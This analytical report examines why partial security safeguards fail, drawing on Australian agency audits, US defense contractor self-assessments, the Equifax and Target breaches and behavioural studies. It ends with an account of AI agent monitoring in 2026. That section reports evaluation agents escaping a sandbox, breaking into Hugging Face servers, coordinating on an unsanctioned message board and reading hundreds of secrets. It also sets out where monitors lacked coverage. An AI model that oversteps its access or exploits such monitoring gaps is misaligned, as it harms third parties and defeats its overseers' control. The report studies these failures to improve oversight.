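A study that followed firms as they added controls would depend on those firms knowing which controls they had, and many don't. Auditors who check what government agencies and contractors say about their own security find some of the claims wrong. Investigators of large breaches have also found safeguards that the victim had bought but which did nothing during the attack.

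### Agencies that grade themselves

Australian federal agencies report on their own security under government rules called the Protective Security Policy Framework. From October 2018 each agency had to rate itself on a four-level scale, rising from "ad hoc" through "developing" and "managing" to "embedded", with "managing" as the required minimum. Four technical measures were mandatory: application control, restricted administrator accounts, prompt application updates and prompt operating system updates. These are known as the Top Four and make up half of the Essential Eight.

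The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) has checked some of these claims against the evidence. iTnews' *Fed govt cyber resilience unchanged since last year* and HR Career's *Cyber immaturity revealed* report on two of its checks, and the legal blog Barnold Law (2021) quotes the conclusions of another.

| Check | Agencies examined | What they had claimed | What ANAO found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | 3 | A level of compliance with the Top Four | Two claims were accurate and one wasn't |
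| 2020 | 18 | Levels up to "managing" | One agency had the full Essential Eight; any others that claimed "managing" were wrong |
| 2021 | 3 | At least one Top Four strategy fully in place | Two had misjudged one such strategy |
| 2022 | 19 | "Managing", at two agencies | Both could show evidence for it |

The three agencies in the 2021 check were the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the Attorney-General's Department and the Future Fund, according to InnovationAus' *Govt fails to meet own cyber standards*. ANAO judged that none was cyber resilient, by which it meant well protected against intrusions and well placed to deal with threats. The Attorney-General's Department ran the reporting framework at the time, so misunderstanding the rules can't be the whole explanation.

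In 2017–18 ANAO warned that shortcomings in the Essential Eight's maturity model could lead agencies to overstate their compliance inadvertently. Suppose an agency finishes a project to install application control on its office laptops, and the manager who ran the project reports the strategy as fully in place because the project is complete. The project left out the servers, and nobody tests whether an unapproved program can run on them. The agency then moves the money to its next priority because it believes this one is finished.

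An inexpensive monthly test could catch this. Someone tries to run a harmless, unapproved program on a few machines picked at random, and every machine should block it. The machines have to be picked from those actually on the network, because a list drawn up by the same project would leave out the same servers.

Self-reporting also affects the national figures. The 22% figure for entities at Level Two comes from the latest official report, ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2026), and is based mainly on a survey of the entities themselves. Libatique's *Australia’s cyber posture shows progress* puts participation at 94%, so missing answers are a small problem, but inaccurate answers could be a larger one. If agencies tend to overrate themselves, the true figure is below 22%.

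GovTech Review's *Cybersecurity in federal agencies improving but more work needed* reports a more reassuring figure for the government's wider security rules, under which 92% of entities rated as effectively compliant overall. Both figures can be right, because the 92% also covers matters such as governance, and the score for technology alone was 79%. But a minister who saw only the 92% would have little reason to ask about the Essential Eight.

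The number of reported incidents wouldn't correct the impression, because only 35% of entities said they reported to ASD at least half of the incidents they observed, according to Information Age's *Govt agencies fail to report cyber incidents*. ASD warned government organisations of possible malicious activity 223 times that year based on its own monitoring, according to iTnews' *Government entities not reporting cyber incidents to ASD*.

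An organisation may not fix its defences even after a serious incident. The department that runs the Australian Parliament's network had a high-profile incident in 2019. IDM's *Parliament House Falls Short on Essential Eight* reports that a later audit by the Australian National Audit Office found seven of the department's eight security strategies below the required standard.

### Contractors with a sale to lose

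The US Defense Department relies on self-assessment too, and its contractors have a stronger motive to score themselves generously. Those that handle sensitive but unclassified information must meet 110 requirements in a NIST standard, SP 800-171. A contractor starts with 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for each requirement it doesn't meet, so a score can fall far below zero.

Government assessors have checked some of these scores. GovCIO Media's *Where the Pentagon's CMMC Overhaul Could Go Next* quotes a claim that contractors report a high score and assessors then score them "100, 150 points less". This is a remark about typical cases, not a published average. No requirement is worth more than five points, so a contractor whose score is 100 points too high must have scored at least 20 requirements wrongly.

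The department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which is separate from CMMI, in 2020 to better verify that contractors protect its information. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), traces the programme's creation and revisions. The current version has three levels. According to SecurityWeek, self-assessments became a condition of contracts in November 2025, and from November 2026 new contracts involving sensitive information would have needed a certificate from an outside assessor.

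That second phase never began, because on 13 July 2026 the War Department (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, suspended it and opened a review of the whole programme. Officials told contracting staff to remove the outside-assessment requirements from new solicitations and existing contracts, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). One reason was a shortage of approved assessors. Another was the cost to small businesses, and more than half of those who responded to the department's request for comments supported the pause, as SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports. By late October a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

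During the pause, the department relies on self-assessments and what its technology office, the DoD CIO, calls "select government-led assessments". This returns most contractors to the arrangement that CMMC was meant to replace.

Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reports that scores have reached a record high while contractors themselves question their accuracy. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, describes the same pattern in surveys by Kiteworks and CyberSheath, which sell products and services to contractors and benefit from such doubts.

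A contractor may know that its score is generous, but the department's belief matters more because the department uses the score to decide who may hold its information. The same gap in knowledge could arise inside a company that runs AI agents if the team that wants wider access for its agents also reports on how well it monitors them.

Outside assessors could spot-check contractors instead of fully auditing every one. If a contractor claimed all 110 points but had 20 requirements unmet, an assessor who asked for proof of ten requirements chosen at random would have an 88% chance of finding at least one that was unmet. Ten answers are too few for an accurate score, but they can show which contractors need a full assessment, and the department could repeat the check every few months. This would also partly address the complaint of its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, that CMMC focuses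 too much on a contractor's state at a single point in time.

### Equifax: a monitor that had stopped looking

Equifax, one of the three big American credit bureaus, lost personal data on at least 145.5 million people in 2017. GAO's *Data Protection* (2018) describes how attackers got in through a website where consumers dispute errors in their credit records. They found a file of unencrypted passwords, used them to get into 48 other databases, and ran about 9,000 queries. A House of Representatives investigation, quoted by Tech Monitor, found that 265 of those queries returned unencrypted personal data.

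Equifax had a device for inspecting this traffic, but it could read encrypted traffic only with a valid digital certificate, a file that proves identity and has an expiry date. When the certificate expired, the device let encrypted traffic through uninspected and raised no alarm. The website kept working, so nobody had a reason to complain.

Official accounts differ on how long this lasted. GAO, which relied heavily on what Equifax officials told it, puts the expiry about 10 months before the breach. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), Equifax had gone 19 months without renewing the certificate. The two periods probably have different end points, since GAO counts to the start of the breach and the committee apparently counts to the renewal in late July 2017. But the attackers first scanned Equifax's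 systems in March, so this explains less than five months of the nine-month difference. The committee's figure has somewhat more support, because its Republican staff reviewed more than 122,000 pages of documents and interviewed three former employees. Equifax disputed many of the staff's findings, according to SiliconANGLE (2018).

On either account, the device could not read encrypted traffic at any point during the 76-day attack. When an administrator renewed the certificate, signs of the intrusion appeared almost at once. The monitor's recall was therefore fine for traffic it could read, but until then it had covered no encrypted traffic and so did nothing to stop the theft.

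The committee found that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 used to monitor important business domains.

It is unclear whether trusting the device changed what Equifax did. If it didn't, this was a gap in coverage and not false confidence. A scan that Equifax ran in March 2017 is a clearer case of false confidence. The US government had just warned of a serious flaw in Apache Struts, software that the dispute website used. Equifax forwarded the warning to its administrators, but the mailing list was out of date and left out the people responsible for that site. A week later, Equifax scanned its network for the flaw but missed it on that site. The clean result gave the company no reason to look again, and the site stayed unpatched.

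Tests with known answers would have revealed both failures. Equifax could have set up a spare machine with the flaw and checked that the scanner found it. It could also have sent a harmless encrypted message through the inspection device to trigger an alert, and treated a missing alert as a fault. A weekly test finds a failure after three or four days on average, and even a monthly one would have exposed the expired certificate long before the attackers arrived. A calendar of expiry dates would have been even simpler, but it would catch only expired certificates, while a test message also reveals a wrong setting or a disconnected cable.

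The other remedy is to make a failed monitor impossible to ignore. If the device had blocked everything it couldn't inspect, the dispute website would have gone down and someone would have renewed the certificate that day. Companies avoid this setting because it turns every small fault into an outage. For AI agents, a reasonable compromise seems to be letting them continue sandboxed work when the monitor stops, but not release code or email customers. Otherwise the dashboard shows no alerts, just as it would if the agents were behaving well, as happened on Anthropic's contractor channel.

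### Target: two alarms and no response

The monitors at Target, an American retailer, worked during the breach of November and December 2013, in which thieves stole the financial and personal information of as many as 110 million customers. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) divides the attack into stages and examines whether Target could have stopped it at each one. The committee's staff worked from press reports and published expert analyses, so their account of what happened inside the company is less reliable than the official accounts of the Equifax breach.

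Attackers entered Target's network with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor and moved to the part that handled payments. Software from the security company FireEye raised urgent alerts as the attackers installed programs to send card data out. Target's antivirus software had flagged suspicious activity on the same server a little earlier.

*Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* (Schneier, 2014) quotes press reporting that dates the FireEye alerts to 30 November and 2 December, before any card data had left Target's network. Target's investigators went back to the logs only after the Justice Department told the company about the breach in mid-December. Target later said its staff had looked at some of the activity and decided it didn't need immediate follow-up.

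In terms of the risk formula, Target's monitoring had recall, but the company did not respond in time. The second alarm only made detection more certain, so it did not reduce the risk, and a third would not have reduced it either.

FireEye's product could also delete malware automatically, but Target hadn't enabled that feature. Security teams often prefer to decide themselves what to delete, since automatic deletion can break legitimate software. This is sensible if the team acts on urgent alerts within hours. Target's response depended on its team doing so, and the breach suggests that the team didn't.

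Target passed its PCI DSS assessment in September 2013, two months before the attack. An assessor can confirm that a company has monitoring software and a written response plan without learning how the night shift will respond to a particular alert.

An unannounced drill would have come closer. Someone places a harmless file on a server, knowing the software will report it as malware, and measures how long it takes anyone to isolate the machine. The clock should stop when the server is offline, not when somebody opens a ticket. If the file had sat there for two weeks, Target would have learned that it should either turn on automatic deletion or change how its staff handled alerts.

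The earlier worked example used a figure of 0.9 for timely response once a company has responders. Target had a security team, but its figure for these alerts was zero. A company should therefore estimate the figure from drills rather than from a staffing chart.

### How common the problem is

We can't estimate how often safeguards fail unnoticed from the Equifax and Target cases. Congress investigated these companies because they had lost the data of a large part of the American population. It doesn't hold hearings about a company that renewed its certificate on time, or about one that left it expired for two years and was never attacked. Investigators also look for failures, and in a large company they will usually find some.

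ANAO's checks are better for this purpose because they didn't start from a breach. Excluding 2020, for which iTnews gives no count of mistaken claims, auditors tested the claims of eight agencies and found that three agencies' claims were wrong. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 76%. The auditors also asked somewhat different questions each time and didn't choose the agencies at random. The result still shows that such mistakes are not very rare among organisations that know they may be audited.

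A company with AI agents can measure its own rate by keeping all its test results, including those the safeguards passed. It can also make wider access depend on those results. If managers in the monitor-first example had widened agent use only after someone had stopped a harmless planted action in time, the first step would have left risk at 100 instead of raising it to 130.

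## Experiments and natural experiments: how people and attackers react to partial protection

The damage a partial safeguard can do depends on how much people and attackers change their behaviour in response. Researchers have measured these changes, mostly in people reading news, flying simulated aircraft or stealing cars.

### Trust in whatever has no warning

After the 2016 US presidential election, Facebook began attaching warnings to news stories that outside fact-checkers had disputed. This was a partial safeguard, because fact-checkers can check only some false stories. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) tested how the warnings changed people's view of stories that had no warning.

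Researchers showed 24 headlines, half of them false, to 5,271 Americans recruited online. One group saw no warnings. For the other group, six of the 12 false headlines carried the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 1, the group without warnings rated the accuracy of false headlines at 0.220 on average. In the other group, the average was 0.187 for false headlines with the label and 0.229 for those without it. The increase of 0.009 for unlabeled false headlines is a real effect but a very small one.

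The effect was larger in a second experiment, with 1,568 people who were willing to share political news online. This time the warning was the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture, and it appeared on 12 of 16 false headlines. People who saw no stamps would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. In the group that saw stamps, the figure fell to 16.1% for stamped false headlines but rose to 36.2% for unstamped ones. Participants had been told that unchecked headlines would carry no stamp, yet 38.3% of this group later said they thought the unstamped headlines had passed a check.

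A third group also saw a "TRUE" stamp on most of the true headlines. With both stamps in use, an unstamped headline had clearly not been checked, and the effect disappeared. People would consider sharing 26.9% of the unstamped false headlines, slightly fewer than when there were no stamps.

When fact-checkers mark some false headlines, readers can reasonably trust unmarked ones a little more. Suppose a reader thinks half of all headlines are true and that fact-checkers, who never make mistakes, check a share c of them. If only false headlines get a mark, the chance that an unmarked one is true is 1/(2 − c), which is 80% if c is 75% and 53% if c is 10%. Pennycook and colleagues use a more general version of this model to show that belief in unmarked headlines should rise whatever the exact values.

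Warnings still lower average belief in false headlines among readers who know the true value of c, the share of headlines checked, because the fall in belief for marked headlines outweighs the rise for the others. Warnings can raise average belief when readers overestimate coverage. If fact-checkers check only 10% of headlines but readers think they check 75%, average belief in false headlines rises from 50% to 72%. For readers who think coverage is 75%, warnings lower average belief in false headlines only if true coverage exceeds 37.5%.

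Pennycook and colleagues similarly estimate from their data that warnings make fake news more credible overall, and more widely shared, if fact-checkers mark fewer than a third of false headlines. The raw averages put the threshold at about 32% for sharing and 21% for belief. They add that the effect may shrink if people realise that most headlines go unchecked.

A dashboard that marks only flagged transcripts creates the same ambiguity, since engineers have to guess whether the rest are clean or unread. Labeling every transcript as flagged, reviewed without a flag, or not reviewed is the equivalent of the "TRUE" stamp. This takes little effort, but it isn't a complete fix, because the stamps in the experiment were always right, while a monitor misses some of the harmful actions it reads. The "reviewed without a flag" label should therefore include the monitor's estimated recall.

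### Less checking

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when they passed points on a map or when a gauge went into the red. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events, and were told that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

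The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students who watched the instruments without it. The aid gave wrong instructions for another six events, and its users followed them 3.92 times on average, even though the screen showed the correct reading.

Skitka published the experiment with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated it as grounds for alarm about modern cockpits. But students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They gave 11.2 more correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and 6.2 fewer on the 12 that it didn't. The aid was worth having unless each of those 12 events mattered more than 1.8 times as much as each of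 the other 88.

An agent monitor could fail that test, because it will probably do worst on unusual actions, and some of the most harmful actions are likely to be unusual. A company should check which kinds of action its monitor misses before letting engineers rely on it.

The students thought the aid announced only about 81% of events when it announced 94%, so their errors are hard to explain by too much trust in it. Alberdi (2009) argues that "over-reliance" is often the wrong description of such errors, and that training and new procedures don't address all their causes. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), links complacency to situations where several tasks compete for a person's attention. The students, who also had to steer with a joystick, were in that situation, as is an engineer who approves an agent's actions while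 writing code.

Skitka also tested some remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. On average they missed 1.85 of six unannounced events, and neither a second person, a prompt to verify each instruction, nor training about these errors made a significant difference. Training did reduce the number of wrong instructions students followed, from 3.84 out of six to 2.59. The second person in each pair also had multiplication problems to solve, so a colleague with nothing else to do might have helped more. Still, a company shouldn't assume that a second reviewer halves the number of missed actions. Setting aside time for review, away from other work, seems more likely to help.

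### More risk

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American car safety rules had failed to reduce road deaths. He argued that drivers who felt safer drove less carefully, an effect known as risk compensation, and that the additional accidents and pedestrian deaths offset any lives saved inside cars. Later research on seat belts has mostly found a much smaller reaction, or no detectable one, and belts save lives on balance.

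That evidence is reassuring about safeguards in general, but it may understate how companies react to a new monitor. A driver who speeds gains a few minutes and could be hurt in a crash, whereas a manager who gives agents access to another system may gain weeks of engineering time, and much of the harm from any failure may fall on customers. Agents' access also has no natural limit comparable to the speed at which a person is willing to drive. Anthropic's engineers came to treat as routine a level of access they would have refused a year earlier, though this doesn't show that safeguards caused the change.

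People can only compensate for protection they know about. A default network block that engineers never run into should therefore cause less extra risk-taking than a monitor the company announces at a staff meeting.

### Harm that moves elsewhere

Airports began to screen passengers with metal detectors in the early 1970s, after a wave of hijackings. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) analysed quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. Hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell after screening began, but kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations rose.

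CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, summarises a review that combined five studies of airport security. Hijackings fell by about 6.25 in each period studied, and other attacks rose by about 6.8. The change in the total was not statistically significant. Four of the five studies used data from within the same two decades, so the five results aren't independent. The studies also counted incidents, so a hijacking that endangers a full aircraft counted the same as a kidnapping.

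A count of attacks can also understate the harm from displacement, because the new attacks may be more severe than the ones they replace. In *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99* (2001), Enders and Sandler write that after the United States strengthened security at its embassies, attacks on the buildings became less common but assassinations of staff outside the grounds increased. The attacks on the buildings had usually injured nobody. Enders and Sandler conclude that governments should also use measures that make every kind of attack harder, such as cutting off terrorists' money.

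For an AI agent, the closest equivalent is to withdraw a login that every route to a system requires.

Displacement also makes protection hard to evaluate. After an attack on the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires in July 1994, police guarded every Jewish institution in the city around the clock. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004) found that car theft fell sharply where the police stood, with no appreciable effect beyond that narrow area. Donohue, Ho and Leahy (2013) re-examined the case in *Do Police Reduce Crime?* They argue that the unprotected blocks are a poor comparison because police moved from them to protected blocks and because crime shifted.

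Suppose two similar districts each have 100 thefts a year. Guards cut thefts in one district to 60, but 20 of the other 40 thefts move to the second district, which now has 120. Total theft has fallen by only 10%, from 200 to 180, but someone comparing the two districts would conclude that guards halve theft. A company that compares monitored agents with unmonitored ones could make the same mistake.

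### Hidden and visible car trackers

Lojack is a radio transmitter, about the size of a pack of cards, hidden inside a car. If a thief takes the car, the police activate the transmitter and follow the signal. American cars with Lojack carry no sticker, so a thief can't tell which ones have it.

Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt found in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998) that car theft fell sharply in central cities where Lojack trackers were available, while rates of other crimes barely changed. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), gives their estimate of one fewer theft a year for every three trackers in central cities. Tracker owners received less than 10% of the total benefit, and the rest went to other people whose cars a thief might have suspected of having one.

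Auto theft fell by 50% in Boston and 35% in Newark after Lojack arrived. Other changes in those cities could account for part of these falls. Even so, according to Gonzalez-Navarro (2008) in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, they are remarkable for a device that was in only about 1.5% to 2% of cars.

Ford installed Lojack in certain new models in four Mexican states, and its dealers advertised which models had it, so thieves knew which cars to avoid. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004. The risk of theft fell by 48% for the protected cars, which meant about 119 fewer thefts a year. In states without Lojack, thefts of the same models rose by about 22 a year, or 18% of the reduction. Thefts of other models did not clearly increase, probably because many thieves were supplying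 a market for particular parts.

The size of the displacement is uncertain. In the 2008 draft, Gonzalez-Navarro concluded that thefts in neighbouring states replaced most of the thefts that Lojack prevented. The published figure of 18% deserves more weight, but the result changed so much between versions that this figure could still be quite inaccurate.

According to the draft, only 40% of cars in the protected models still had an active tracker after three years, because owners could let the service lapse. The effect on theft stayed about the same. Thieves seem to have responded to the chance that a car was protected, even when that chance was fairly low.

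Hidden protection therefore also deters attacks on unprotected targets, while visible protection can divert attackers to them. A company that can review only a tenth of its agents' work might do better to pick that tenth at random each day than to review the same few teams all year. Random selection also gives a more representative picture of what agents do across the company. The most dangerous systems still need full coverage, because a one-in-ten chance of review is too low when a single action could be disastrous.

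But while thieves who don't know which cars have trackers are more careful with all of them, engineers who don't know which agents have a monitor may be less careful with all of them, as readers were with unstamped headlines. The company should therefore tell its engineers what share of work it reviews and that any particular task has probably not been reviewed, but it shouldn't publish what it has selected for review that day.

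### When a reaction cancels the benefit

Under the break-even condition from the theory section, a safeguard stops helping once the extra exposure it encourages outweighs the share of harm it removes. We can apply this condition to these results only roughly, because doing so treats extra trust in a false headline as if it were extra exposure to a harmful action.

| Reaction | Measured size | When it cancels the benefit |
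|---|---|---|
| Belief in unmarked false headlines | Up 4% | The monitor removes less than 4% of harm |
| Willingness to share unmarked false headlines | Up 21% | The monitor removes less than 18% of harm |
| Noticing events the aid missed | Down 39% | The monitor removes less than 28% of harm, if people alone would catch half |
| Car thefts in other states | 18% of the thefts prevented | A displaced theft does over 5.4 times the harm |
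| Attacks other than hijackings | 109% of the hijackings prevented | A displaced attack does over 0.9 times the harm |

To explain the third row, suppose engineers who approve agents' actions catch half of the harm on their own. Once a monitor is added, their catch rate falls by the same proportion as the students' did, to about 31% of the harm the monitor misses. The monitor from the earlier example, which removes 50.4% of harm, is still well worth having because it reduces the harm that gets through from 50% to 34%. If the engineers had stayed alert, that figure would have fallen to 25%.

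The monitor that read 99% of traffic but covered only 40% of expected harm removed 25.2% of it. With the same loss of attention, the harm that gets through rises slightly, from 50% to 52%. If nobody responds to the alerts, the monitor removes nothing and the harm that gets through rises to 69%, a relative increase of 39%. The 30% increase assumed in the monitor-first example was therefore not extreme.

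All of this depends on how much harm people were catching before the monitor was installed. If engineers caught only 10% of it, the same loss of attention lets little extra harm through, and a monitor that removes more than about 4% of harm is an improvement. A company can check which case applies by planting harmless test actions among the actions engineers are asked to approve, both before and after it installs the monitor. A weak monitor can do the most damage at companies where people review carefully.

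Reactions can also add up. If engineers pay less attention and managers also widen agents' use by 21%, the harm that gets past the stronger monitor is about 42% of the original exposure instead of 34%. This is still better than 50%, but the monitor delivers only about a third of the improvement it would have if nobody had changed their behaviour.

### From car thieves to AI agents

The findings about readers and pilots apply fairly directly to the people who supervise agents. The main doubts are whether professionals behave like students and online volunteers, and whether a reaction measured over an hour lasts for months. The findings about thieves and terrorists are harder to apply because their relevance depends on what the agent is doing.

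Simple mistakes don't move to unmonitored systems, but an agent that pushes too hard to finish a job may look for a way around a restriction. The embassy case is a warning about such agents because the route left open may be more dangerous than the one the company closed.

An agent that deliberately worked against its owners might resemble a thief more closely, but deterrence would still be less dependable. Trackers deter thieves because thieves could go to prison. It is unclear what an agent would lose if caught, beyond failing at its task or having its access withdrawn. So a company shouldn't expect to match the Lojack result, in which protecting 2% of cars helped to protect the rest.

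Displacement could also be greater for agents than for thieves. A Mexican thief who wanted a particular Ford had to travel to another state to find one without a tracker. An agent may be able to try another tool within seconds, and a company may run thousands of copies of one model, which would tend to try the same alternative. The 18% figure is better read as evidence that displacement can be modest when switching targets is difficult than as a forecast for software.

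Gonzalez-Navarro could measure displacement only because insurers recorded thefts in every state, including those without Lojack. Records from the four protected states alone would have shown 119 fewer thefts a year but none of the 22 extra thefts elsewhere. A company should therefore log all of its agents' routes before it blocks or monitors some of them, even if it can't yet monitor the rest.

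## Observed deployments: agent monitoring inside AI companies in 2026

In spring 2026 OpenAI monitored almost all the work of its internal coding agents. In July, agents doing a different kind of work broke into another company. OpenAI's monitoring rollout is the best documented at any AI company, because OpenAI published several accounts of it and let outside researchers examine parts of it.

### March: nearly all of the coding traffic

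OpenAI described its monitor in March, in *How we monitor internal coding agents*. The monitor used the company's GPT-5.4 model to review coding sessions after they ended. It had access to the whole conversation, including the agent's written reasoning (its "chain of thought"), tool calls and their results. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, less than 0.1% of traffic remained outside its coverage, mainly in bespoke or local setups. That figure applies only to internal coding traffic.

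In one case, OpenAI learned from the monitor that its own instructions had encouraged an agent to misbehave. OpenAI reworded them, which made similar incidents rarer but didn't end them. AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks* reports that each of the most common kinds of misbehaviour affected less than 1% of traffic, and that sabotage had appeared only in synthetic tests. OpenAI began with broad, delayed monitoring of coding agents and planned to add real-time blocking of high-risk actions later.

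### May to July: five warnings

Hugging Face is a platform where people share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether models can find and exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards it applies to customers' models, in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents escaped during an evaluation, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, mostly in search of answers to the evaluation's tasks. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this.

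OpenAI had several chances to notice. The table follows the chronology in OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | Warning | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The significance didn't reach the leaders who handled the July response |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged an agent scanning the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
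| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a shared software service | Responders took the service offline and removed the agents' access, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts | Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |

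The break-in at Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, after the first three warnings. The people who investigated on 27 June found the message board, but eight days later the people leading the response didn't know it existed. OpenAI concedes that some early signs should have led to an earlier response.

On 19 July, responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 UTC, about five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. During that delay, at 14:43, agents were reading 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from one of OpenAI's own cloud services.

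Most of this account comes from OpenAI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also investigated, with help from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Their three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the late-May sighting and the slow response on 19 July.

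### Would the missing safeguards have worked?

OpenAI concludes that guardrails it already used for customers would have flagged the activity as unsafe. One of them, auto-review, has a second model check commands that need special permission before they run. In preliminary tests on records of the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tried. OpenAI also estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face.

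That estimate is probably too favourable to the monitor, because OpenAI tested it on an incident it had already studied to improve the monitor's ability to recognise this type of behaviour. The monitor's recall on an unfamiliar incident could be much lower.

On 27 June a person had investigated an alert about this evaluation and let it continue. If the new monitor had sent its warning to the same staff under the same rules, they might well have made the same decision. Scanning a network can look normal in a test of hacking ability, so responders needed a rule specifying which behaviour was prohibited even in such a test.

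OpenAI had a good reason to turn off blocking during the evaluation, since a safeguard that stops a model from attempting an attack also prevents anyone from measuring whether the model could succeed. But that reason didn't extend to monitoring, because OpenAI could have run the same classifiers in shadow mode, with alerts for any activity outside the sandbox, without affecting the score. Anthropic lost the flags on its contractor channel in much the same way.

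OpenAI could also have seen some of the danger in the evaluation's design. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI could have listed the unsolved tasks in advance and either removed them or monitored them first, using a small fraction of the resources needed to monitor everything.

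### Why the evaluations had no monitor

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused monitoring on the workloads it considered riskiest. These were internal use of its most advanced models and the largest reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Both can combine a capable model with tools, sensitive systems and network access. Because OpenAI prioritized these workloads, it did not monitor every run that used tools.

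Starting where the risk is highest is sensible, and harm-weighted coverage requires something like it, but it depends on knowing where the risk is. ExploitGym combined a capable model, tools and a task that called for hacking, and the main reason to rank its risk lower would have been the sandbox. OpenAI had tested that sandbox, but agents found previously unknown flaws in a service the sandbox was allowed to reach.

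A small error in such a judgement can reverse the order. Suppose unmonitored coding agents cause an expected loss of 20 a year, and an escape from an evaluation would cause a loss of 500. If the company thinks the chance of an escape is 1% a year, the expected loss from escapes is 5 and the coding agents come first. Above 4%, the evaluations should come first. Few companies could tell a 1% chance from a 5% chance for a model they have just trained. When a workload ranks low only because of one other safeguard, the company should recalculate the ranking assuming that safeguard fails.

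According to *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026), METR estimated that 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring before 21 July, compared with roughly 75% to 94% of other agentic traffic from the strongest models, with substantial uncertainty. The ineligible share was therefore somewhere between 8 and 31 times as large for this other traffic. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) examined the system as it stood on and before that date, so the estimates don't show how well OpenAI's later changes worked.

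### Was training covered?

Press accounts of METR's review, such as *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026), differ from OpenAI's account on whether the old system covered reinforcement learning. OpenAI's own documents are not fully consistent either. On 18 August, OpenAI named reinforcement learning runs as a main focus of its monitoring, and on 26 August it wrote that it had monitored "many" of its most advanced ones. But in a technical report released the same day, OpenAI put the focus on internal coding "rather than research workloads", which include training.

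OpenAI probably monitored some training runs but not others. The word "many" is consistent with this, and the technical report describes where OpenAI concentrated its monitoring without ruling out monitoring elsewhere.

Whether a monitor covered training matters because the problems began there, with the first message-board post coming from a training run on 12 May. OpenAI later reviewed a run that contributed to the model behind most of the incident. It found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems and serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents had both increased as training went on. If no monitor covered that run, OpenAI needed wider coverage. If one did, either it missed the behaviour or nobody acted on its flags, and extending the same monitor to more runs would have achieved much less.

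### Did the high figure cause complacency?

OpenAI's accounts show that its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the evaluations where the harm arose, so their performance on coding traffic made no difference to it.

There is little evidence that the 99.9% figure made OpenAI complacent. None of OpenAI's accounts describes a decision that the figure changed, such as approving a riskier evaluation or letting one continue after an alert. The on-call staff on 27 June may never have thought about coding coverage.

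There is a better case that OpenAI trusted the sandbox too much. It restarted the evaluations two days after finding that agents had taken over a service inside the research environment, and after it had repaired the flaws it knew about. Even this might have been an ordinary misjudgement under time pressure. OpenAI could help settle the question by publishing the reasons staff gave when they approved the evaluations, let them continue in June and restarted them in July.

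### August: stop first, then resume in stages

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored code execution in a more limited and secure form, then decided separately for each workload whether work could resume.

For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. In mid-August, its largest planned run was still on hold, as were a significant number of workloads involving Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment research in the move to the new environments.

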